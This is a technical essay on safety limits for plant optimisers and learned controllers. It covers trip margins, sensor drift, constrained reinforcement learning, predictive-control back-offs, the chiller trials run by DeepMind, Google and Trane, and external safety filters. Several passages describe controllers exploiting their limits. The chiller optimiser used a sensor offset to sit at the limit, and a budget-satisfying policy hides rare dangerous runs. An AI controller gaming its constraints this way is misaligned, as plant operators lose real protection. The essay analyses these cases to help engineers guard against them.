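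A minute is a reasonable allowance for a temperature trip. Gould estimates 15 to 60 seconds for one that closes a 450 mm steam valve. Up to 40 seconds of this is the delay before heat gets through the thermowell, the metal pocket that protects the sensor. The worst-case heating rate also has to allow for anything the optimiser might do. If it controls the feed as well as the cooling, engineers should calculate the rate with the feed valve fully open.

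The spare 6 °C may shrink over time, because sticking valves and fouled sensors slow the response. Dearden discusses a common rule that a trip should act within half the time available after its set point. This allows the response time to grow by about 7% a year for ten years, by which point it has doubled. On the reactor, a two-minute response would use up another 4 °C and leave 2 °C spare. If the response time grew by 10% a year, it would reach about 2.7 minutes after ten years, and the temperature could pass 220 °C. Dearden suggests allowing 2% a year for equipment in clean service, which would use up less than 1 °C of the reactor's margin over ten years.

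Limits also need to allow for sensor drift. According to the automation standards body ISA (2000), the nuclear industry drew up its standard for trip settings in the 1970s after many reported events in which engineers had not allowed enough for drift. The US nuclear regulator's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (NRC, 2021) endorses the current version, which requires an allowance for each random error that covers 95% of cases with 95% confidence.

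The NRC also describes a long-running question about how to combine drift over several periods. Suppose a manufacturer specifies drift of 0.25% of the sensor's range every six months, and the plant calibrates the sensor every two years. Adding the four periods gives 1%. Treating them as independent random errors, and taking the square root of the sum of their squares, gives 0.5%. For a sensor with a 400 °C range, these are 4 °C and 2 °C. If the reactor's 2 °C allowance came from the square-root method but the sensor drifted steadily in one direction, the spare margin would actually be 4 °C.

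### The alarm, the controller's limit and the target

An alarm counts as protection only if the operator has time to act on it. Akintoye and Harrow cite an industry recommendation of at least 20 to 30 minutes for a safety alarm. They simulated three faults in one section of a chemical plant, and each left the operator far less time than that. In the worst case, the reactor heats up by 80 °C in 20 minutes, so the alarm would have to sound at 140 °C, 45 °C below the normal running temperature. An alarm at 195 °C therefore cannot count as protection against lost cooling. It still helps with slow faults, giving the operator 20 minutes before the trip if the temperature rises by a quarter of a degree a minute.

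The optimiser's 195 °C limit has to allow for disagreement between the control sensor and the trip's sensor. If the control sensor reads 2 °C low and the trip's sensor reads 2 °C high, then when the control sensor shows 195 °C, the actual temperature is 197 °C and the trip's sensor shows 199 °C. With a limit of 196 °C, the same errors could stop the plant unnecessarily. Setting the alarm at 195 °C too is convenient, because every alarm then means that the temperature has reached a limit the optimiser was supposed to stay below.

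The target must be lower still, by a margin that depends on which failures the plant should survive without a trip. If a standby pump takes two minutes to restore the water, the reactor can heat by 8 °C in that time, so it must be below 192 °C when the main pump fails. If the optimiser holds the temperature with a standard deviation of 1 °C, a target of 190 °C keeps the reactor below 192 °C about 98% of the time, ignoring sensor error.

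| Level | Temperature | What the gap above it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel in danger | 220 °C | |
| Highest workable trip setting | 206 °C | Sensor error, response time and heating after the feed stops |
| Trip | 200 °C | Spare margin, partly for ageing |
| Alarm and optimiser's limit | 195 °C | Disagreement between the two sensors |
| Highest target that usually survives a pump failure | 190 °C | Restarting the water and normal variation |
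| Normal target today | 185 °C | Extra room that the optimiser could use |

### The shape of the envelope

Many limits need more than a maximum. Some equipment has a forbidden band in the middle of its range, like the rough zone of the turbine at Sayano-Shushenskaya. A controller given only a minimum and a maximum could settle in the band. Averaging two safe settings can also give an unsafe one. For that turbine, halfway between 200 MW and 600 MW is 400 MW, which is well inside the rough zone. The machine still has to cross the band sometimes, so the limits should state how quickly it must cross and how often it may do so.

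Rates of change need limits too. If a thick steel vessel heats too fast, its inner surface expands before the outer one, which strains the metal. The reactor might therefore have a heating limit of 1 °C a minute during start-up, even though every temperature on the way is safe.

Time can also be part of a limit. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Operating Window* includes running time alongside upper and lower limits. Suppose a seal on the reactor can stand 194 °C for a total of 100 hours a year. To stay within this limit, an optimiser needs a running total of those hours as well as the current temperature. But if it plans only a few hours ahead, it could use all 100 hours in the first week of January and leave none for an emergency in February. A daily or weekly allowance would prevent that.

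### Compressor surge

Some limits can only be set on a combination of variables. The classic example is surge in a centrifugal compressor, which uses spinning wheels to push gas from low pressure to high. If the flow is too low for the pressure it has to overcome, the gas runs backwards. The outlet pressure then falls, the flow recovers, and the cycle repeats, sometimes violently enough to damage the machine. *Surge Control and Dynamic Behavior for Centrifugal Gas Compressors* (Kurz, White and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual defence, a recycle valve that sends some of the compressed gas back to the inlet to keep the flow up.

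A compressor's minimum safe flow depends on its speed. Turbomachinery Magazine's *Practical anti-surge systems for turbocompressors* gives the surge flow as proportional to speed and the pressure rise as proportional to speed squared. If the surge flow at full speed is 100%, surge at 90% speed starts at about 90% flow and 81% of the full-speed pressure rise. A compressor carrying 95% flow is outside surge at 90% speed but in surge at full speed. A table that listed a minimum flow of 90% and a maximum speed of 100% would allow both operating points.

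Kurz and colleagues define the surge margin as the operating flow minus the surge flow, divided by the operating flow. At 95% flow and 90% speed, the margin is 5/95, or about 5%. A 10% margin would need 100% flow at that speed and 111% at full speed. A single minimum flow for all speeds would have to be 111%, and the compressor would waste energy recycling gas whenever it ran slower. According to King, in *Practical Process Control Part 27*, a fixed minimum, typically with a 15% margin, is good enough for simple constant-speed machines such as a site's air compressor.

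The surge limit also shifts with the temperature and composition of the gas. Kurz and colleagues correct for this by dividing both the pressure term and the flow term by the quantities they share, such as gas temperature and density. These cancel out, so the limit barely moves when the gas changes. This is useful for any optimiser, because a nearly fixed limit is much easier to enforce.

Formulas alone do not settle where a compressor's surge limit lies. Turbomachinery Magazine's *Myth* (2015) warns that surge also depends on the surrounding pipes, and that extrapolating the limit from a few low-speed tests can be dangerous for machines with several wheels. The safety margin must also cover delays. Control Global's *Discussing an advanced method of control and protection of compressors* lists the size and speed of the recycle valve and the length of the recycle line as deciding factors.

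### Writing the limits down

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires many plants that handle hazardous chemicals to record safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and to evaluate the consequences of going outside them. The plants must separately state their operating limits, and how to correct a deviation, in their operating procedures. According to Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, operating limits mark where a process upset begins, while safe limits mark where the equipment or process becomes unsafe.

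Audits often find only one set of limits, or important variables missing. Some plants give their alarm settings as limits, though many of those settings exist to protect product quality. An engineer setting up an optimiser could easily copy them, assuming they were safety limits. Chemical Processing's auditors recommend checking the table of limits against the plant's hazard study. For example, if the study lists high flow as a cause of an accident, the table should have a limit for flow.

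An overly cautious limit can also be a mistake. Louisiana Law Blog describes an operator who never plans to run above 175 psi and so records 180 psi as the safe limit, even though the equipment can take much more. The recorded limit does not show where the danger starts, so anyone who later wants to give an optimiser more room will not know how much is safe.

Undocumented limits are worse. AIChE describes a plant whose solvent tanks needed new level devices, installed at the proper height. The tanks had avoided overflowing only because the person who ordered the solvent never bought enough to fill them past 85%, a habit no procedure mentioned. An optimiser that took over the ordering and bought in bulk to save money would have removed the only protection.

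Refineries also document limits, called integrity operating windows, that protect equipment from slow damage such as corrosion. Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020) describes the American Petroleum Institute's three categories. Exceeding a critical limit causes rapid deterioration, typically within hours to days. Exceeding a standard limit increases damage over weeks to months, and informational limits track long-term damage. Standard limits seem especially easy for an optimiser to abuse, because the extra product raises its score immediately but the thinning of the pipe wall isn't detected until the next inspection.

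### Limits that move

A correct limit can become wrong without anyone changing it. Suppose a new catalyst makes the reactor's worst-case heating 50% faster, so that the temperature rises 6 °C during the trip's response and 12 °C after the feed stops. With 2 °C of sensor error, a trip at 200 °C then lets the temperature reach 220 °C, leaving no spare margin. This is a realistic worry, since AIChE notes that many refinery units run at higher throughput than their designers planned, and often on quite different feeds.

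Wear and weather mostly affect the cooling, which can weaken when deposits build up in the jacket or the water is warm in summer. Engineers could recalculate the limit for each condition, but a limit on how far the cooling valve opens accounts for these changes automatically. Suppose the reactor should always be able to remove 5 °C a minute, one degree more than the worst-case heating. Normal heating is 3 °C a minute, so the valve should be no more than 60% open in steady running. If it opens further, the optimiser has to cut the feed, whether the cause is deposits, hot weather or a slow pump.

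Software can also move a limit on its own. King describes compressor controls that widen their surge margin after a surge. Tightening a limit this way is fairly safe, because the worst result is usually lost output. Loosening one should require a person's approval, since a faulty sensor might be making the process look safer to the software than it is.

Under OSHA's rule, a plant must review a change to its technology or procedures before making it. The review covers the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The plant must then train the affected staff and update its documents. The NRC has stricter rules for nuclear plants, which must either obtain a licence amendment for certain trip settings or follow a calculation method that the NRC has already approved.

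If an engineer asked to raise the reactor's 195 °C limit to 197 °C, this kind of review should quickly find that the change could shut down the plant unnecessarily. The sensors disagree by 4 °C, so the trip could read 201 °C when the display shows 197 °C. The reviewers could approve the change if the plant first installed better sensors.

### Wide limits or narrow ones

Narrow limits reduce output and can cause needless shutdowns, while wide ones leave less margin for error. Lowering the reactor's trip to 196 °C, for example, would add 4 °C of protection, but small sensor errors would then shut down the plant during normal operation. Restarting is also risky, and operators who see too many false trips may start to bypass them.

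Better equipment and knowledge ease this trade-off. If the trip took 30 seconds instead of a minute, the reactor's limit could be 2 °C higher. King notes that predicting surge more accurately lets a compressor run closer to its limit and use less energy. However, an optimiser would probably keep the process close to the relaxed limit, so any error in that limit would matter all the time.

Gould's refinery shows how two trips can work better than one. Spray water cooled the steam to 230 °C before it reached the older pipes. If part of the spray failed, the steam would pass 280 °C after 44 seconds, but the pipe wall would take almost seven minutes to get that hot. The control system might fix the problem in that time by adding more of the remaining spray. If all the spray failed, the pipe wall would reach 280 °C in about five minutes.

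A single trip at 280 °C would cause unnecessary shutdowns, while one at 400 °C would miss the partial failure, because in the simulation the steam levelled off at 393 °C while the pipe still overheated. Gould therefore proposed both trips, with a five-minute delay on the lower one and none on the higher one. The delay gives the control system a chance to recover, but the safety calculation assumes that the control system does nothing. The same assumption should apply to an optimiser, however well it has performed.

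The proposed margins are still thin. After the delay, the lower trip has 72 seconds to work. Its response could take 60 seconds, but the rule that Dearden discusses would allow only 36. Shortening the delay to four minutes would give the trip 132 seconds, enough to satisfy the rule even if the response takes 60 seconds. The upper trip, which has 79 seconds, is harder to fix because engineers cannot lower its setting much without reaching the 393 °C of the partial failure. It would need a faster sensor or valve.

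## Building the limits into the controller

Some limits apply to the optimiser's commands, and others to their effects. If the reactor's cooling valve must never be less than 20% open, the software can exclude smaller openings from the possible commands, and the limit holds as long as the program works. The 195 °C limit is harder to build in because the optimiser controls the temperature only indirectly, through the valve. The temperature responds later, by an amount that depends on the feed, the reaction and the state of the cooling jacket. An optimiser can stay within such a limit only by learning from past violations or using a model that predicts them, so any guarantee is only as good as that experience or model.

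### Penalties

The simplest method is to make the limit a soft constraint, which penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. A penalty that grows in proportion to the violation can avoid the small excess that a squared penalty always leaves. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (Gracia, Krupa and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty of this form in a predictive controller. A heavy enough penalty makes the controller choose the same plan as an outright ban would, as long as some plan meets the limits, but the weight required depends on the price of the product.

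Designers can also rank the limits. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha, 2025) describes an optimiser trained to set the water flow through four chillers, which cool water for air conditioning at an Australian university. The optimiser received no reward for saving electricity until it met the two most important limits, which were to match the buildings' demand for cooling and to keep the returning water within a temperature range. Over a two-month evaluation, electricity use was 66 MWh, compared with 92 MWh under the existing rules, a saving of 28%. The comparison seems to rest on models fitted to the plant's records, not on live control.

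The optimiser treated the minimum load on each chiller as an ordinary penalty combined with the energy score, not as one of the two top limits. It broke this minimum more often than the old rules did, in short periods when the buildings needed less than 300 kW. The minimum is 20% of capacity, which is 340 kW for each of the three large chillers and 142 kW for the small one, so only the small chiller could have run within its limit at those times.

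Restricting what the optimiser can do may help more than adjusting its penalties. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, trained 288 policies to control a simulated industrial polymerisation reactor directly, with a high penalty for breaking a limit. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches within the five hours allowed for each. Of those, only two broke limits in fewer than 5% of recorded states, and the better of the two broke them in 1.54%.

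They then gave the learning program a narrower job. Plants usually run such reactors by a recipe, for example "raise the feed at this rate until the contents reach this mass". The new policies only set the recipe's 14 numbers, such as feed rates, temperature setpoints and PID tuning, and the PID loops ran the reactor. All three recipe policies completed 50 batches without breaking a limit, and the batches took over an hour less on average than with a hand-tuned recipe. With only 50 batches, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6% of batches, at 95% confidence. These results come only from simulation, although Brandner and Lucia plan a test on a real process.

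### Limits on the average

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps violations out of the score and counts them separately. At each step, the policy receives a reward *r* for performance and a cost *c* for unsafe behaviour. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard problem, which is to find the policy π that will

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

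Here E is the average over many runs, γ is a number of at most 1 that gives later steps less weight, and d is the budget for violations. Most algorithms solve this through the Lagrangian, which turns the budget into a price:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Training alternates between improving the policy, with λ as the penalty per unit of cost, and adjusting λ by the rule λ ← λ + α(J_c(π) − d), where α sets the size of the change and λ never falls below zero. If the policy spends an average of 0.3 minutes a run above 195 °C, against a budget of 0.1, then with α = 5, λ rises by one. Unlike a fixed penalty, λ adapts when the product's value changes. If that value doubles and the engineers retrain the policy, λ rises until the average time above 195 °C is back within the budget.

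However, the average can hide dangerous runs. Suppose the reactor makes one run a day, the cost is the number of minutes above 195 °C, and the budget is 0.1 minutes a run. A careful run earns 100 points and never exceeds the limit. A bold run earns 140 points, but the temperature climbs at 3 °C a minute for ten minutes, reaches 225 °C, and takes another ten minutes to come back down under full cooling. (This ignores discounting and assumes that the trip fails to act.)

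The highest-scoring policy within the budget makes one bold run in every 200, chosen at random. It averages 20/200 = 0.1 minutes above the limit and 100.2 points per run. The Lagrangian gives the same answer. At λ = 2, the penalty for the bold run's 20 minutes above the limit equals its extra 40 points, so the share of bold runs doesn't affect the penalized score, and the budget sets that share at one in 200. The algorithm has solved the problem correctly, but the vessel still exceeds 220 °C almost twice a year.

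Kushwaha and colleagues cite a 1999 result by the mathematician Eitan Altman that the best policy under such constraints may have to choose its actions at random, so the example is not a special case. A real policy's rare bad runs would more likely be accidents that follow an unusual disturbance, but the average would hide them just as well.

Counting minutes also gives 196 °C the same cost as 225 °C. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for testing these algorithms, uses an all-or-nothing cost for speed limits and a cost that grows with the violation for height limits. With a growing cost, the bold run would use more of the budget, but any budget above zero would still allow some bold runs.

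### On average, almost always or always

A controller can also be designed to keep a limit with a stated probability, and it matters whether that probability applies to each step or to a whole run. Suppose the reactor stays below 195 °C with a probability of 99.9% at each one-minute step. If violations occur independently, about 38% of eight-hour shifts will contain at least one. Keeping 99% of shifts free of violations would require a probability of about 99.998% at each step. Real violations tend to cluster, so fewer shifts would have a violation, but those shifts would spend longer above the limit.

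*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) brings hard limits into the same framework by setting d, the limit on average cost, to zero. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if violations practically never happen.

A budget of zero makes Lagrangian training difficult. The multiplier λ falls only when the average cost is below the budget, and cost can't be negative, so λ can never fall. If it starts too low, the policy may stay unsafe, and if it starts too high, the policy may stay too cautious to do its job. Most researchers therefore allow some violations. Wagner and colleagues give 25 as a typical budget in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, and the budget in *CRAX* is adjustable. Kushwaha and colleagues note that when a limit must hold at every step, designers often enforce it with something outside the policy, such as a safety filter that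 checks each command.

Bloor and colleagues observe that process plants usually need limits to hold while the policy is learning as well as afterwards, whereas standard constrained methods mainly address the finished policy. A policy that ends up safe may have reached 220 °C many times during training, which is unacceptable unless the training took place in a simulator.

A proof of zero violation may not cover early learning. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy an algorithm tries after an initial estimation phase is safe. During that phase, policies may break the limit by a bounded amount, and the upper bound on the phase's length grows with the square of the number of states. The limits in the proof also seem to apply to a policy's expected results rather than to each step.

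### Tightened limits in a predictive controller

A model predictive controller can apply a limit directly by rejecting any plan in which the predicted temperature exceeds 195 °C. Since predictions are sometimes too low, control engineers give the controller a stricter limit than the real one and call the difference a back-off.

Suppose the reactor's prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and the engineers want 99% confidence. Since 99% of errors fall below 2.33 standard deviations, the back-off is 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5 °C and the controller's limit becomes 191.5 °C. An optimiser whose objective rewards higher temperatures will plan for exactly that temperature most of the time. The real temperature then exceeds 195 °C about 1% of the time, or 14 minutes a day. Reducing this to about one minute a year would require a limit of about 188 °C, and the bell curve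 would have to be accurate for errors so rare that the plant has probably never recorded one.

The calculation also depends on the 1.5 °C figure. The table gives the results if the controller keeps planning for 191.5 °C but the real errors are different.

| Real errors | Chance of exceeding 195 °C | Time above 195 °C each day |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 1.5 °C, as assumed | 1% | 14 minutes |
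| Standard deviation of 2 °C | 4% | 58 minutes |
| Standard deviation of 3 °C | 12% | 2.9 hours |
| Standard deviation of 1.5 °C, but the control sensor reads 2 °C low | 16% | 3.8 hours |

The engineers would soon notice a standard deviation of 3 °C, because the temperature would be above 200 °C for about three minutes a day and the plant would keep tripping. The sensor that reads low causes more time above the limit but is harder to notice, because the reactor would reach 200 °C for only a few minutes a year and the controller's own chart would look normal.

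Engineers can also choose the back-off by testing instead of assuming a bell curve. Gracia and colleagues ran their predictive controller on a Siemens industrial controller connected to a simulated cooled reactor. The reactor had a temperature limit of 117 °C and minimums for product concentration and production rate. Each test run covered about two hours of operation, with a fluctuating feed temperature and a random change of target.

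With no back-off, 96.9% of 1,156 runs stayed within every limit. A back-off of 1.5 °C on the temperature, with similar allowances on the other two limits, raised this to 99.5%, and 3 °C on the temperature raised it to 99.8%. In 1,000 fresh runs of the 1.5 °C version, 99.6% stayed within every limit. Tripling the weight of the penalty for violations made almost no difference to safety and roughly tripled the computing needed. With tighter limits, the reactor sometimes could not reach its target.

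These tests support a formal guarantee, with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, that at most 3% of new runs will have a worse violation score than the fifth-worst test run. The guarantee holds only if future disturbances resemble those in the tests, so a fouled cooling jacket that the simulator left out would invalidate it. The 1,156 test runs represent 100 days of operation. By the same formula, cutting the 3% to 0.1% would take about 35,000 runs, or more than eight years of operation. In practice, nearly all of that testing has to be done in simulation, and the guarantee then applies only to the simulated reactor.

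A strict limit can also leave the controller without a plan. Suppose a disturbance has pushed the reactor to 196 °C and no valve opening can bring it below 195 °C in the next ten seconds. A controller that accepts only plans within that limit finds none, just when the plant most needs a command. Gracia and colleagues avoid this by making every limit except the physical range of the next command a soft constraint with a heavy penalty. Their controller can therefore always find a plan, but that plan may exceed 117 °C.

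### The DeepMind, Google and Trane chiller trials

A learned optimiser on real equipment faces the same problems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two live trials of about three months each, which DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a supplier of building control systems. One optimiser controlled the chillers for several university buildings, and the other controlled the chillers for a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The method built on the one Google used to cool its own data centres.

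The optimiser made a decision every five minutes, in four steps:

1. It generated about 100,000 candidate actions. Each was a combination of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. The software built the list to satisfy 59 constraints on the settings themselves, so the optimiser could not break these.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the results of each candidate over the next 15 minutes. They estimated the energy use, and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained measurements would reach.
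3. The software discarded any candidate for which the average of the ten predictions, plus α times their standard deviation, exceeded a limit. In the trials α was 1.
4. It chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a charge for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of decisions it instead tried a promising but uncertain candidate, to collect useful data.

Suppose the ten networks predict an average peak of 193.5 °C for a certain valve opening on the example reactor. If their standard deviation is 1 °C, adding it to the average gives 194.5 °C and the software keeps the candidate on the list, but if it is 2 °C, the sum is 195.5 °C and the software discards the candidate.

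The ten networks had the same design and were trained on the same data, but with different random starting values and in a different order. Their predictions tend to differ most for conditions that the data rarely cover, so the third step is strictest where a single model would be least reliable. This counters the optimiser's curse, which would otherwise be strong in a search of 100,000 candidates. But the predictions can also agree and all be wrong, for example if a faulty sensor supplied the data.

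Setting α to 1 is also fairly lenient. If the standard deviation captured all the uncertainty and the errors followed a bell curve, a candidate right at the edge would break its limit 16% of the time, compared with 1% for the tightened limit of 191.5 °C. This was acceptable because the building managers allowed small violations of these 24 constraints. The engineers had considered penalties, but found it very hard to get anyone to say how many points to deduct for a violation.

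The optimiser and Trane's existing rule-based controller ran the chillers on alternate days. The analysis left out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The optimiser used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Luo and colleagues present a violation record for one trial, in which the optimiser met the 24 constraints most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. This is a good result for a new controller, but it falls short of never exceeding a limit. Some of the violations by both controllers occurred because the engineers had set constraints too tight.

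### Problems with the constraints, the models and the sensors

Writing down the constraints took a lot of work. The building managers could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but had never had to list every rule in mathematical form. Sometimes the rules conflicted and no candidate passed the third step. The old controller then took over, and a person had to flip a switch before the optimiser could resume. The same happened if the optimiser broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance.

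The engineers found other faults by comparing the two controllers. In several cases the old controller had done something sensible that the optimiser's constraints prohibited. The engineers worked with Trane to relax these constraints. At a chemical plant, this kind of change would need a formal safety review.

A less obvious fault of the neural networks was that their predictions often did not depend on the actions. The old controller followed fixed rules and seldom varied its settings, so a network could predict the measurements well from the other readings alone. Such a network is useless for enforcing a limit, because it predicts the same peak for every candidate, and the third step keeps all of them or none.

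The engineers caught this with model unit tests, which check whether a prediction changes by the right amount when one setting changes. One test takes a moment when the chiller setpoint was 42 °F, changes the setpoint by half a degree, and compares the predicted change in energy use with the change that physics and past data suggest. The engineers worked out a few dozen such relationships and used the average test result as their main criterion for putting a new model into service. Giving the networks only 50 of the 176 available measurements improved the test results, even though ordinary prediction accuracy sometimes got worse. Training only on data from days when the optimiser was in control also helped, although there was about ten times as much data from the old controller.

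The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short to enforce a rule against switching chillers on or off more than once in two hours. So the engineers used hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers.

Some temperature sensors drifted, and their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. One chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The optimiser learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave a reading of 45 °F on the pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is right if the pipe's sensor was accurate. If that sensor read 2 °F low, the water was 2 °F over its limit. A model can learn from the readings that two sensors disagree, but an independent measurement is needed to tell which is right.

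Luo and colleagues could not measure how much each of their remedies contributed, because the trials were too short to test them separately.

### Newer algorithms for hard limits

Some recent work applies the back-off to learned policies. Bloor and colleagues describe methods that choose the back-off while training the policy, so that the limit holds with a stated probability instead of on average. When the limits are known in advance, another method searches for the best action within them at every step, much as a predictive controller does.

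Wagner and colleagues designed their algorithm, SB-TRPO, to eliminate violations. At each training update, it estimates the largest reduction in violations that a small change to the policy could bring. It then requires the update to achieve a fixed share of that reduction, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to improve performance. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version, with a finite number of states and exact calculations, ends up with the best performance possible without violations, where violations can be avoided entirely.

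They compared it with ten earlier algorithms on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, in which simulated robots must avoid hazards or stay below a speed limit. The table covers four of the tasks and two of the earlier algorithms. Each entry gives the share of runs with no violation, then the average task score, counting any run with a violation as zero.

| Task | SB-TRPO | Constrained Policy Optimization | PPO-Lagrangian |
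|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot with a speed limit | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 58%, 510 |
| Car circling | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 86%, 7.5 |
| Car pushing an object past hazards | 71%, 0.38 | 93%, −1.3 | 65%, −0.13 |
| Car reaching a goal past hazards | 66%, 1.4 | 82%, −0.73 | 45%, 1.2 |

Constrained Policy Optimization prioritizes safety whenever a policy exceeds its limit. It was safer than SB-TRPO on the two hardest tasks in the table, but its negative scores show that it barely attempted them. SB-TRPO performed those tasks but broke a limit in about one run in three. When Wagner and colleagues gave the earlier algorithms a budget of 15 instead of zero, they became much less safe on the easier tasks and performed hardly any better.

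In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) aim for safety during training as well. They add a layer between the policy and the robot that uses a model of the robot's motion to alter any action that would cross a limit. An earlier version weakened every movement towards or away from a nearby limit, so a robot close to a limit had trouble moving away. The new version weakens only movements towards the limit. On the reactor at 194 °C, it would weaken a command to close the cooling valve and pass on a command to open it.

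In simulations of an air-hockey robot and a drone, violations stayed close to zero throughout training, and the new version learned faster than the old one. The guarantee assumes a perfect model, and a few small violations occurred when the air-hockey arm moved fast, probably because the model left out the arm's torques and its low-level controller. A reactor model that left out the delay in the cooling jacket could cause the same kind of error.

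None of these recent results comes from a working industrial plant. Gracia and colleagues came closest, with real control hardware and a simulated reactor. Magliano and colleagues tested the new version of their method only in simulation, though the earlier version has refined a policy on a real air-hockey robot. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place where violations do no harm, and recommend combining their algorithm with safeguards that act while the finished policy runs.

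## Checking every command outside the controller

An optimiser's built-in limits depend on its own code, model and training data, so a fault in any of these can make the limits fail. Engineers therefore put a separate program between the optimiser and the plant to check each command just before it takes effect. The program can pass the command, correct it, or switch the plant to a simpler controller. The simplest checks compare a number with a fixed maximum, while the most complex predict the plant's future state.

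### Clamps and rate limits

A clamp keeps a command within a fixed range. If the reactor's optimiser sends a temperature setpoint of 250 °C, a clamp with an upper limit of 190 °C changes it to 190 °C. When a setpoint is that far out of range, it is probably better to reject it and keep the old one, since the optimiser may have made other errors too.

Clamps need no model, and an engineer can test one in minutes. They work less well on valves, because the right opening depends on the state of the plant. A minimum cooling of 50% would stop the reactor from overheating at the normal heating rate, but would also keep the reactor from warming up after a shutdown. A minimum of 20% would allow the warm-up, but the reactor could then heat by 1.8 °C a minute and go from 185 °C to the trip temperature in just over eight minutes.

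A rate limit restricts how quickly a command can change. At 0.5 °C a minute, a setpoint takes ten minutes to move from 185 °C to 190 °C, which gives operators time to notice. On the cooling valve, the limit should apply only to closing. If the valve could open by no more than 10 percentage points a minute, a closed valve would need five minutes to reach the half-open position that balances normal heating, and the reactor would warm by 7.5 °C in the meantime.

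NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industry, recommends a procedure for handling commands from outside the control system. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* lists its steps as authentication and authorisation, verification, mapping, acceptance and mapping verification. On the reactor, the control system might confirm that the sender may change the temperature setpoint, check the requested value, and translate the outside name for that setpoint into the plant's own. According to Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, the architecture that includes this procedure gives outside software access without changing the existing control structure.

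The sender learns the status of its request but no details of the plant's internal systems. This protects the plant's know-how, but a sender that knows too little may keep making bad requests, as Joo and Kim's agents did.

### False readings and silence

A controller can compute a sensible command from a false reading, so the checking program should also test the inputs. A temperature of 900 °C probably means a broken wire. A jump of 5 °C in ten seconds is also a fault, because the reactor cannot heat by more than 4 °C a minute. A reading that stays exactly the same for ten minutes suggests a stuck sensor, since real measurements fluctuate slightly. Slow drift passes all three tests and can be detected only by comparing the sensor with another one.

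The optimiser may also stop sending commands. Suppose it has set the cooling valve to 30% to let the reactor warm up a little from 190 °C, and then its computer crashes. The valve stays at 30%, the temperature rises by 1.2 °C a minute, and the trip stops the plant after 8 minutes and 20 seconds.

A watchdog prevents this with a timer that restarts at every new command and hands over control if it runs out. With a 30-second timer, the reactor would warm by only 0.6 °C before the handover. However, a program whose calculation has frozen may keep resending its last command, restarting the timer each time. Each message should therefore carry a counter that advances only when the optimiser finishes a new calculation.

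### Handing over to the fallback controller

The reactor's fallback controller could be its original PID loop with a setpoint of 185 °C, but a careless handover to it can disturb the process. While the optimiser holds the reactor at 193 °C, the idle loop measures an error of 8 °C and keeps accumulating that error. When the loop takes over, it would open the valve fully, and the temperature would fall by 3 °C a minute.

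Engineers avoid this by making the idle loop track the actual valve position and temperature. When it takes over, it starts with the valve where the optimiser left it and a setpoint of 193 °C, then lowers the setpoint to 185 °C over, say, 16 minutes. If the temperature is already too high, the loop should skip the gradual start and cool at once.

### A filter that follows the temperature

A safety filter adjusts its limits to the state of the plant. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes it as monitoring the system and modifying commands when it detects a risk. One common type uses a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the system is from its limit.

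On the reactor, let *T* be the temperature, *u* the share of full cooling, from 0 to 1, and *q* the heating rate without cooling. Full cooling removes 6 °C a minute, so the temperature changes at the rate

dT/dt = q − 6u

The barrier function is the remaining margin, h = 195 − T, and the reactor is within its limit as long as *h* is not negative. The filter allows the margin to shrink, but only by a fixed fraction *a* of what is left each minute:

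dh/dt ≥ −a·h

The margin shrinks exactly as fast as the temperature rises, so this is the same as

dT/dt ≤ a(195 − T)

*Safe-SDL* (2026), which covers automated laboratories, gives the same condition for a chemical reactor. Substituting the heating equation gives q − 6u ≤ a(195 − T), and solving for *u* gives the least cooling the filter accepts:

u ≥ (q − a(195 − T)) / 6

The table gives this minimum for *a* = 0.2 per minute, with the normal heating rate and the worst case.

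| Temperature | Minimum cooling, q = 3 °C a minute | Minimum cooling, q = 4 °C a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 180 °C | 0 | 0.17 |
| 185 °C | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 190 °C | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 195 °C | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The filter passes the optimiser's cooling command unchanged if it is above the minimum, and otherwise raises it to the minimum. When a plant has several valves, the filter looks for the smallest overall change that meets the condition, as *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes.

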